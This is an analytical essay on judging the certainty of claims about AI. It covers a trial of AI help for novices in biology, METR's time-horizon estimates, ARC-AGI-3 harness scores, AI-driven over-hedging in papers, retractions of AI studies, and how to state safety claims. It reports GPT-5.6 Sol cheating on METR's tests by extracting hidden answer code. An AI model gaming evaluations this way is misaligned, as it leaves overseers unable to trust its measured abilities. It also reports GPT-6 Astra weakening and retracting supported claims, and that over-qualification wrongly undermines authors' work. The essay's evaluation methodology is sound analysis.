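| Publication bias | Positive results reach print more often than null ones | A company reports only the benchmarks on which its model did well |

Reviewers rate a particular claim rather than a study. Under Guyatt and colleagues' method, they choose a threshold, either no effect or the smallest effect patients would care about. If the confidence interval crosses the threshold, they lower the rating for imprecision.

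Whether a claim is downgraded can depend on the size of the benefit it asserts. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the pooled trials had 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52 fewer. The claim that the drugs save some lives keeps its rating because the whole interval shows a benefit. The claim that they have an important benefit drops one level if the smallest benefit worth having is ten lives per 1,000, because the true figure could be six, but it keeps its rating if five lives are enough.

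Reviewers consider a two-level cut if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, or if "may" would describe the result better than "likely".

### Rating a trial of AI help in the laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial on the question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

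The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

So few people finished that this comparison is very weak. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

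They therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. Its best estimate was that people are 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals end at the same number by coincidence.) People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, even though they didn't finish the whole sequence more often.

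Rating a claim from this trial requires deciding how much help would matter. If the threshold is a doubling of the success rate, the best estimate is far below it, so the claim to rate is "access to mid-2025 models does not double a novice's chance of completing the core tasks". Its rating starts at high because the trial was randomised.

- **Imprecision:** Without AI, 6.6 novices in 100 succeed. The interval puts the figure with AI anywhere from 1.6 to 17.2, and a doubling would be 13.2. That costs one level. With only nine successes in the entire trial, "may" is a better word than "likely", so the claim loses a second.
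- **Risk of bias:** The participants knew whether they had AI, but the staff who judged their work did not. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Neither problem seems serious enough for another cut.
- **Inconsistency:** There is only one trial of this size, so there is little to compare it with.
- **Indirectness:** The claim covers the same models, people and tasks as the trial, so it loses nothing here. A claim about making a virus from scratch would lose more, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some tasks.
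- **Publication bias:** An AI industry body helped to fund the trial and had a seat on the board that authorised publication. But the team registered the trial in advance and published a null result for its main outcome.

The claim ends up rated low. The table also includes ratings for the more positive claim from the combined analysis, and for both claims as applied to the models of October 2026. All four ratings are illustrative, and another reviewer could reasonably disagree with them.

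| Claim | Mid-2025 models | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| AI access does not double a novice's chance of completing the core tasks | Low: two levels for imprecision | Very low: indirectness as well |
| AI access makes a typical laboratory task somewhat likelier to succeed | Low: one level for imprecision, one for the unplanned analysis | Low: no further cut |

The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) bases the downgrade for indirectness on how likely the size of the effect is to differ substantially. Newer models could easily help more. Practice could too, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk from frontier models.

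Better models could overturn only one of the two claims, the upper limit on how much AI helps. The claim that AI helps at least a little would be overturned only if newer models were less helpful. That could happen for the public, because the trial used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and a newer model with strict filters might refuse to help at all.

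The ratings also depend on the threshold. If only a tripling would matter, the whole interval is below the threshold, and the first reason for downgrading the claim no longer applies. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, but readers can't rate that claim without a definition of "substantially".

A fair restatement would be that mid-2025 models may not have doubled novices' success in this laboratory, and that the evidence about later models is very weak. The published figures of 5.2% and 6.6% would not change. The claim would be weaker only in its interval, the conditions it covers and its certainty.

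### METR corrects a number, then declines to give one

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Its test suite has about 230 tasks that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR fits a curve to each model's results,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$, the chance is exactly 50%.

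In March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The software had penalised steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too flat. Strong models pass most of the suite, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were too long. The fix cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR used the first of the four ways here and changed the number. That was the right choice because the mistake had a known cause and METR still had the data to recompute the results, so it didn't have to withhold any claim.

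The same post describes doubts that are much larger than the mistake. These are some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time:

| Analysis | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the fix | 11 h 59 min |
| As if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes | About 9 h |
| With a rough correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
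| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is counterintuitive because better performance gives a *shorter* horizon. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. Removing them makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

METR kept the standard estimate because reasonable alternatives mostly fall within its confidence interval, which often extends by a factor of two in both directions. That is defensible, but the interval is slightly misleading because it makes an error in either direction look possible, while most of the alternatives METR tried give lower estimates. "About 12 hours, and probably less" would be a better summary for Opus 4.6.

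The size of a claim also depends on its conditions. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon is only about 70 minutes, so leaving out "half the time" makes the claim much bigger. In January, one of the main time-horizon researchers warned in a note for METR that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, and that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently. The human times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

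Then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the test, more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates:

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
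| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts wasn't neutral, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from under two working days to over five working years. The suite couldn't have settled the matter anyway, because only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder noted. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the situation to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots.

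METR said that none of the three estimates was a robust measurement, so it withheld the claim but still showed the calculations. This seems right, because an average of the three would have no meaning, and giving only the standard estimate of 11.3 hours would have hidden how much the result depended on one scoring rule.

METR did keep a broader conclusion, that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI. A trend is weak evidence about whether one particular model has departed from it, so this conclusion deserves only modest confidence. METR's wording, that the evidence leads it "to believe" this, is about as strong as it should be. (Whether someone should rely on such a conclusion for safety is a separate matter.)

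### Two correct scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for those features two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, where it lost its reasoning after every move, and 38.3% with both features on, as they are in ChatGPT.

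ARC Prize split the claim about Astra into two by narrowing the conditions. One score measures how Astra does under the same rules as everyone else, and the other measures how it does with the tools its maker built for it. Neither score corrects the other. Someone comparing companies needs the first, while a buyer may care more about the second. ARC Prize now labels both on its leaderboard.

Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison they should have withheld because Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW had published the same comparison. With the same harness for both models, Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points over Sol. That is still very large, but the mixed comparison put the gain at 92 points.

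It is easy to leave out a claim's conditions, even for people who know them well. OpenAI gave the 99.9% in its launch post without naming the harness in that sentence. ARC Prize's summary reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but explains only further down that this was with the Provider Adapter. Scores also depend on reasoning effort. Across six effort settings, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The full claim should therefore name the harness and, at least for the lower score, the effort setting.

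### Cutting too little and cutting too much

Authors often claim more than their evidence supports. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much more. Eight language models found the relevant evidence for 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, then scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). A claim is partially overstated if the evidence supports some parts of it but other parts go beyond the evidence.

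Two researchers rated 30 examples each, and the agreement between the human and automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. That is good enough to pick out claims for a person to check, but not to decide their wording. An author also can't tell from a score of 0.6 which of the four reductions to make. The method compares a claim only with the paper's own evidence, so it can't detect faulty evidence, and a claim based on Heron 2's misattributed logs could get a perfect score of 0.

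A claim can become overstated even within a single careful paper. In their results, Hong and colleagues write that the interval from their combined analysis is "likely ruling out" effects above 2.62 times. In the discussion, they describe the same interval as "excluding" effects over 2.6. The second wording is more certain, although the number, conditions and evidence are the same.

The opposite error, weakening a claim too much, has become easier to make now that authors use AI to revise their papers. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 77 paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT and asked for versions that would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra retracted 7.9% of the claims and weakened or narrowed another 38%. No other model retracted more than 1%. When asked only to polish the text, the models added almost no unsupported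 qualifications.

Two doctoral students checked a set of Astra's rewrites against the full papers and agreed that 48 claims had changed. Both thought 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 unnecessary, and they disagreed or were unsure about the rest. They judged every change warranted where both considered the original claim overstated or contradicted, but judged all four changes to claims they both considered supported unnecessary.

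Astra made some of its mistakes because it saw only one paragraph at a time and couldn't tell whether evidence elsewhere in the paper supported a bold claim. For example, one paper concluded that summaries from the journal eLife simplify research more, and its readability scores confirmed this, but Astra rewrote the conclusion as unproven.

The added qualifications were less useful than the retractions. The two students checked 60 qualifications from Astra and two other models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. Four human readers found Astra's more defensive versions harder to read and thought the authors sounded less certain, though they answered every comprehension question correctly either way. AI reviewers, however, preferred the qualifications. Their overall scores fell by 0.82 points out of 10 when another model removed the qualifications, though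 part of the drop may reflect other content lost in the trimming.

These samples are small, especially the one with four readers, but they suggest that authors who weaken a claim should be able to connect each change to a particular fault or gap in the evidence. "The score covers 350 tasks because the other 150 had leaked" does this, but "Results may vary" doesn't, because it would apply equally well to a claim with nothing wrong with it.

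### Does GRADE suit AI tests?

GRADE suits trials like Hong and colleagues' quite well because, as in medical trials, people receive some form of help and researchers measure whether it works. It fits benchmarks less well. A comparison of two models on the same 1,000 tasks under the same conditions is neither a randomised trial nor an observational study of patients. A starting rating of low would be too harsh, because neither model was given easier tasks, but a rating of high would ignore the large difference between a test score and useful work. GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating are still a good checklist for benchmarks, but its starting levels aren't much help.

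The speed of model releases is a more serious problem. A drug stays the same while researchers test it, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the laboratory trial, and participants began using them. The results appeared six months after the trial ended. Even METR's automated tests can't keep up with every release, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some models.

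Repeating the laboratory trial for each new model would be impractical. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need two groups of about 320 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance threshold. It would need roughly four times as many people in total as Hong and colleagues recruited, and would take another eight weeks.

As a strict user of GRADE might point out, certainty about current models is very low if nobody has tested them, so the label is accurate. But a label that applies to nearly every claim about current models is little help in choosing between those claims. Users would have to give the same rating to an upper limit that new models have probably exceeded and to one that has gone untested for only a month.

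The ratings would be more useful if each one included a date and the name of the model tested, as with any out-of-date claim. A rating of "low certainty for mid-2025 models" would then stay on record and not be lowered whenever a company releases a new model. It would also help to record in which direction better models would move the result, since they may overturn a claim that AI can't do something but usually not a claim that it can. Smaller tests could then show when an old upper limit needs rechecking. For example, if novices with a new model got much further in their first week than earlier novices did, the rating should be lowered without waiting for a full trial.

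## When have whole studies of AI been withdrawn, and when were they left standing?

Between May 2025 and April 2026, MIT disowned a well-known paper on AI and scientific discovery, its business school took down another on ransomware, and a journal retracted a study of ChatGPT in education. Other disputed work has not been withdrawn, including a conference paper that won an award. The cases differ in how serious the fault was and in whether anyone had the power to act on it.

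### ChatGPT and learning

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in the Springer Nature journal *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*. They pooled 51 studies and concluded that ChatGPT has a large positive effect on students' learning performance. Their effect size was g = 0.867, where

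$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{ChatGPT}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation $s$ (the typical spread of individual scores). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size puts the average student with ChatGPT ahead of about 81% of the students without it. According to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026), Wang and Fan suggested that governments could bring in policies to promote ChatGPT in schools and universities.

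Critics found faults almost at once. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic reported numerous errors in the data extracted from the original studies, inconsistent reporting and problems with the analysis. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), they also argued that Wang and Fan's own chart of results implied an effect closer to 0.5. An effect of 0.5 would put the average ChatGPT user ahead of about 69% of the other students.

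Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, examined 20 of the 51 pooled studies, none of which a similar meta-analysis had used, and had to discard four. One duplicated another study, one had no suitable control group, one was itself a meta-analysis, and a journal had already retracted the fourth.

Ingebrigtsen and Lukic spent two weeks corresponding with the authors, then urged the journal to consider retraction. The editor retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, just under a year after publication. By then its web page had received nearly half a million visits.

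The retraction notice cites "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that "undermine the confidence the Editor can place in the validity of the analysis", but doesn't identify them. It also says the authors had not responded to the journal, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026).

A correction lowering the claimed effect from 0.867 to a moderate 0.5 would not have been enough, because the 0.5 came from the same badly extracted data. The authors weren't answering letters, let alone extracting the data again. Even the direction of the effect was in doubt, since *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* found that the evidence of a benefit disappears after allowing for publication bias.

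Retraction was therefore the right remedy, and it fits COPE's newer ground of lost confidence. The notice is much less satisfactory, because a teacher who reads it can't tell whether the problem lay in Wang and Fan's arithmetic or in the studies they pooled. Only a problem in the pooled studies would affect other research on ChatGPT.

Both were at fault, and the weakness of the studies affects a paper that nobody seems to have retracted. Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis, also from 2025, reported an effect of g = 0.70 and shares 31 articles with Wang and Fan's. Lawson and colleagues checked whether the students with and without ChatGPT had otherwise received comparable teaching:

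| Finding | Wang and Fan (46 comparisons) | Deng and colleagues (63 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups had matching teaching methods | 4 | 11 |
| The groups had different teaching methods | 17 | 19 |
| Too little information to tell | 25 | 33 |
| Students could use ChatGPT during the final test | 8 | 7 |
| Methods, practice and time all clearly matched | 3 | 6 |

When the methods differed, the difference nearly always favoured the ChatGPT group. For instance, one group might get help from ChatGPT with a set of problems while the other got no help. A higher score would then show that help is useful, but not that ChatGPT helps more than a teacher or a textbook. In one study that Deng and colleagues included, students took a translation test with ChatGPT while the control group translated by hand, so the scores provide little evidence of what anyone had learned.

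Given these findings, Deng and colleagues' conclusion should be downgraded. Students in the ChatGPT groups often scored higher, but the studies can't show that ChatGPT was the reason. Retraction would be too severe, because much of the problem is missing information. If we assume that the groups matched wherever the studies don't report whether they did, 43 of the 63 comparisons pass.

The rest of this literature may be no better. In Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Ben Williamson describes a preprint in which František Bartoš and colleagues examined almost 70 meta-analyses of AI and learning. They found severe publication bias and results that varied enormously between studies. In another preprint, Patrick O'Neill audited a sample of such papers and concluded that none gave a valid basis for its claims. Neither preprint had been peer reviewed.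 If they are even roughly right, Wang and Fan's paper was unusual mainly because critics documented its errors and asked an editor to act.

### AI and the discovery of materials

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper on arXiv about AI use at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. The paper reported that teams with AI discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*.

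MIT says in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It cites student privacy laws as a reason for not disclosing the outcome of its review, so readers can't tell from the statement whether anyone invented the data.

Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom the paper acknowledged in a footnote, had taken their concerns to the university. MIT held a confidential review in early February 2025 and published its statement on 16 May, about six months after the paper appeared. MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to ask arXiv to withdraw the paper. When he didn't, MIT made the request itself and also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the paper.

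MIT believed that only an author could submit a withdrawal request, so it argued that the paper might violate arXiv's code of conduct. MIT could discipline a student, but it had no authority over arXiv. It could still warn the public, and Acemoglu and Autor wrote that the findings "should not be relied on in academic or public discussions of these topics". Their statement was in substance a retraction, although they hadn't published the paper.

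Of the three cases, this was the clearest one for withdrawal. An outsider could redo Wang and Fan's analysis from the published studies, but nobody can recompute the 44%, or replace it with a smaller figure, from data whose origin MIT won't vouch for. The weakness of MIT's notice is that readers have to trust a review they can't see, though the university had little to gain from disowning a celebrated paper by one of its own students.

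Readers also had no official warning between February and May. A writer at the Good Science Project had questioned the paper months before MIT commented publicly, asking among other things how a first-year student had found time to classify 3,000 sets of lab notes by hand in several unfamiliar fields. Such doubts justify asking for the data, though they don't prove anything. If the paper had been in a journal, an editor could have published an expression of concern while MIT investigated.

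### Ransomware and AI

On 10 April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells security products.

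The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks. It came from labelling eight criminal groups as users of AI and counting every attack by those groups, as shown by their totals in the paper, which add up to exactly 2,272. Even if the labels were right, this wouldn't show that AI drove the attacks, because a group that once used a chatbot to polish an email would have all of its attacks counted.

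The labels were also poorly supported. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, notes that the paper cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and that none of them mention AI. Sorting the eight groups by the source that the paper's table gives for each shows how much of the total this affects:

| Source cited in the table | Groups | Attacks | Share of all 2,811 |
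|---|---|---|---|
| CISA advisories | LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV/BlackCat, BlackBasta | 1,707 | 60.7% |
| A web page about AI attacks expected in 2025 | Akira | 314 | 11.2% |
| Security companies' pages on particular attacks | Cactus, DragonForce | 177 | 6.3% |
| A report that calls the group AI-powered | FunkSec | 74 | 2.6% |

Without the groups whose labels rely on CISA's advisories, at most 20% of attacks remain. If only FunkSec keeps its label, the figure is 2.6%, even if AI played a part in every FunkSec attack.

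The security researcher Kevin Beaumont led the criticism in late October 2025. He wrote, as quoted in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that firms that respond to attacks find the usual causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the paper's methods. MIT Sloan took the paper down soon afterwards, roughly seven months after its date, and gave the accompanying article a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

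The only notice on MIT Sloan's own article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, is an editor's note saying that the school has removed references to a working paper that is "being updated following recent reviews". In the note, the school doesn't name the paper, mention the 80% figure or admit an error.

The 80% claim needed a retraction, because most of the figure rests on unsupported labels and the counting method undermines the rest. MIT Sloan instead removed the text without publicly telling readers to stop believing it. The note could be defended as a provisional step, since working papers are drafts and the authors may have needed time, but it still had to say which work was in doubt. If their records are sound, the authors could perhaps keep the finding that eight groups carried out about 81% of the recorded attacks, though that is a claim about organised crime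 rather than AI.

### Disputed papers that stayed in force

In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI method could arrange the components of a computer chip in under six hours and match or beat human engineers' results. Other researchers questioned whether it did better than existing software and said they lacked the code and data to check. Google's team replied that the critics hadn't run the method properly and had skipped its pre-training. In September 2023, *Nature* attached a note warning that the performance claims were in question. A year later, it published an addendum from the team without retracting the paper.

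The note was a suitable response while the editors looked into the dispute. Retraction would have needed stronger evidence that the comparison failed. But an addendum by the authors is a poor substitute for an independent test on the same chips, so the claim that the method beats its rivals is less certain than the original paper made it sound.

Machine-learning conferences have no editor who could attach such a note. *Privacy for Free*, one of ICML's Outstanding Papers of 2022, concerned dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a much smaller artificial one. Dong and colleagues claimed that models trained on the artificial data could perform well while protecting the privacy of the people in the original data.

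Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied the same year. According to *Position*, they found that the method was no more private than a naive alternative and did worse than a standard privacy technique. They also argued that the paper's proof was empty because one of its assumptions was stronger than its conclusion. In the same way, assuming that someone is over 1.8 metres tall validly proves that they are over 1.5, but anyone who doubted the conclusion would have at least as much reason to doubt the assumption.

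If Carlini and colleagues are right, neither the experiments nor the proof supports the main claim, and the paper should be retracted. This judgement is conditional because *Position* gives only the critics' side. The conference had nobody to make a final judgement, so readers were left with both the paper's award and the critics' rebuttal.

*Position* gives other examples in which no formal notice appeared, even when an author doubted the results or the error was quite small. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results weren't reproducible. Readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. A 2020 OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback gave an equation for how far a model's output shifts when the best of several answers is picked.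 Later researchers showed that the equation gives only an upper limit. An erratum would fix that, but according to *Position*, nobody is known to have checked whether the error changes the results of studies that used the equation.

There was no good reason to withdraw the papers on model collapse, by Shumailov and colleagues in *Nature* and by others at conferences. Critics attacked the assumption that each new model would learn only from its predecessor's output, which *Position* compares to training GPT-5 only on GPT-4's output. The critics didn't dispute the data and accepted that the conclusion follows from the assumption.

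A toy example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a "model" learns only the average and variance of $n$ numbers, then generates $n$ new ones for its successor to learn from. A sample's variance around its own average tends to be slightly too small, so after $k$ generations the expected variance is

$$E[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2.$$

With 100 numbers per generation, only about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations, and the model has nearly lost the unusual cases. But if half of the numbers in each generation are fresh real data, the expected variance settles within about 2% of the original. Both results are correct under their own conditions.

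The right remedy is to narrow the claim from "future models will collapse" to "models will collapse if they learn only from their predecessors' output". *Position* shares several authors with the critiques, so it isn't a neutral source on which assumption is realistic. The answer depends on how much human writing developers keep in their training data, which a retraction can't settle.

### Invented references at NeurIPS 2025

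An independent analysis found a different sort of fault in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Each cited one or more works that don't seem to exist, probably because a language model had made them up. The fault is easy to prove, but its effect on the papers' claims is much harder to determine.

The conference's board argued that these references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given a language model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the citation. The board also said that working out the implications would take significantly more effort.

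In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman replied that authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so an invented reference is invented evidence. She would treat invented references as seriously as invented experimental results, regardless of how many there are or how they got there. She limits this to references that a reader can't trace in a reasonable time, which excludes misspelt names and wrong page numbers. She argues that authors who use a language model without checking its citations either don't understand its errors or don't make accuracy a priority, and that machine-learning researchers can rarely claim they didn't understand.

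The board thinks someone has to examine each paper before deciding on a remedy, and that most would probably need only a correction. If Hullman's comparison with invented results is right, all 53 papers have a fault that journals treat as grounds for retraction. She doesn't draw that conclusion herself. She thinks it matters little whether NeurIPS lets the 2025 authors correct or retract their papers, and she mainly objects that the board missed a chance to say it wouldn't tolerate this in future.

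The board is right that the remedy should depend on the paper. An invented experiment has no real results to recover, but a garbled citation may still refer to a real source. Hullman herself mentions a friend who gave a language model a complete and correct list of references to format, and the model added a non-existent paper with the friend as an author. Deleting that line would have fixed the error without affecting any claim.

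Other invented references would do more damage. If a proof relies on a theorem from a paper that doesn't exist, or a new method claims to beat a score that nobody reported, the authors have to find a real source or withdraw the claim. A reference in an opening paragraph about the importance of the topic usually supports nothing that readers care about. A reader can tell the difference by deleting the reference and seeing which claims no longer have support.

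Hullman's argument about carelessness is a better reason to inspect the rest of a paper than to retract it unread. But her criticism exposes a gap in the board's position. The board said the papers weren't necessarily invalid and that finding out would take more work, but it didn't say who would do it. Fifty-three papers is not many for a conference of that size to check, and the conference could reasonably ask the authors to do most of the work by supplying a real source for each claim.

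Conferences find it easier to impose penalties before publication. In the comments on Hullman's post, a reader quotes an email from AISTATS, a smaller machine-learning conference, which had banned reviewers from using language models to write their reviews. When it caught reviewers breaking the ban, it lowered the decision on their own submissions by one level, and 15 papers went from acceptance to rejection. The penalty had nothing to do with whether the papers were sound, so it would be a bad model for retraction, but it shows that a conference can enforce a rule it has announced in advance.

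### Did the severity of the fault decide the outcome?

| Study | Alleged fault | Who could act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and learning | Wrongly extracted data and a faulty analysis | The journal's editor | Retracted after just under a year |
| AI and materials discovery | Data that MIT doesn't trust | The author or arXiv; MIT could only ask | Disowned by MIT after about six months |
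| Ransomware and AI | Attacks counted as AI-driven without evidence | MIT Sloan, its publisher | Removed after about seven months |
| Google's chip design | A disputed comparison | *Nature*'s editors | Warning after two years, then an addendum |
| *Privacy for Free* | An empty proof and no gain over simpler methods | Its authors | Left standing |
| Model collapse | An unrealistic assumption | *Nature*'s editors for one paper, the authors for others | Left standing |

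The severity of the fault partly explains these outcomes. The paper with the most serious fault, untrustworthy data, lost its standing fastest, even though no editor was responsible for it. The model-collapse papers had the mildest fault and were not retracted, although *Nature* has the power to retract.

The seriousness of the fault doesn't explain why *Privacy for Free* has not been withdrawn. The objections to it, if correct, are at least as damaging as those to the ChatGPT study, whose critics could write to an editor. The three withdrawn studies came from education, economics and security rather than from a machine-learning conference, and each carried the name of a journal or university. Probably, a serious fault leads to withdrawal only if some institution feels responsible, and that institution's habits then determine how good the notice is.

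Publicity could instead explain why some studies were withdrawn and others weren't. MIT said it acted partly because of the paper's prominence, and MIT Sloan acted only after public ridicule. But Doc2Vec hasn't been retracted, even though it is also very well known and often cited.

A handful of cases can't settle the question. We know about these because someone noticed a fault and objected publicly, so they leave out bad papers that nobody challenged and papers that authors withdrew quietly. Judgements of how serious the faults were also depend heavily on the critics' accounts, and it's hard to rate a fault impartially knowing that the paper was retracted. A proper test would take a large random sample of papers with published critiques, have experts rate the faults without knowing the outcomes, and then compare what happened to equally faulty papers in journals and at conferences.

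## Do safety claims need a stricter rule than capability claims?

Safety claims often need a stricter rule because many of them state that something never happens, so a single counterexample can disprove them. Leaving a false safety claim in place can also do far more harm than withdrawing a true one by mistake. These reasons aren't specific to safety, so capability claims with the same features deserve the same treatment.

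### "Never" and "rarely"

"The model cannot do X" and "the test environment is isolated" are claims that something is absent, while "the model fails less than 1% of the time" is a claim about how often something happens.

Suppose Alder announces that Heron 2 cannot break into a properly secured server, and a tester then gets it to break into one. Alder has to withdraw the claim, even if Heron 2 had failed at the same task a thousand times before. If Alder had claimed only that Heron 2 succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts, one success after a thousand failures would be consistent with the claim.

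Someone first has to check that the counterexample happened and that the claim covers it. The server may still have had its factory password, or the tester may have supplied the difficult step. Alder should suspend the claim during this check.

Tests give lopsided evidence about absence. One success proves that a model can do something, while any number of failures shows only that it hasn't yet done it under those conditions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's tests give "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompts, more training or longer runs could bring out more. (The laboratory trial of novices had a similar limit, since it could put a ceiling on how much AI helped but couldn't show that it didn't help.)

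Authors can avoid some of this trouble by reporting what they looked for and when. In August, METR (2026) wrote that it had made an initial scan of its evaluations and currently had no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties during them. If METR finds a case later, that sentence will still be an accurate record, although it should no longer reassure anyone. The broader claim that no agent has hacked anyone during the evaluations would be false. That claim is more reassuring, but an initial scan can't justify it.

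### What one failure does to a rate

Suppose Alder tests Heron 2's safeguard with 300 independent dangerous requests, and it blocks them all. The true failure rate may still be above zero. A safeguard that lets through an average of one request in 500 would block all 300 more than half the time.

The usual way to limit the rate is to find the highest one that would still produce so few failures 5% of the time. For $k$ failures in $n$ trials, this upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

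$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

With no failures, the equation reduces to $(1-p)^n=0.05$, and the answer is roughly $3/n$.

| Failures in 300 trials | 95% upper bound | "Below 1.2%" | "Below 2%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | Supported | Supported |
| 1 | 1.6% | Not supported | Supported |
| 2 | 2.1% | Not supported | Not supported |

Alder has observed a failure rate of only 0.33%, so the one failure doesn't show that the true rate is above 1.2%. But if the true rate were 1.2%, about 12% of such tests would still produce at most one failure, so Alder can't rule that rate out. About 95 more trials without a failure would restore the stronger claim. Alder would have to fix that number beforehand, because someone who keeps testing until the bound is low enough will sometimes succeed by luck.

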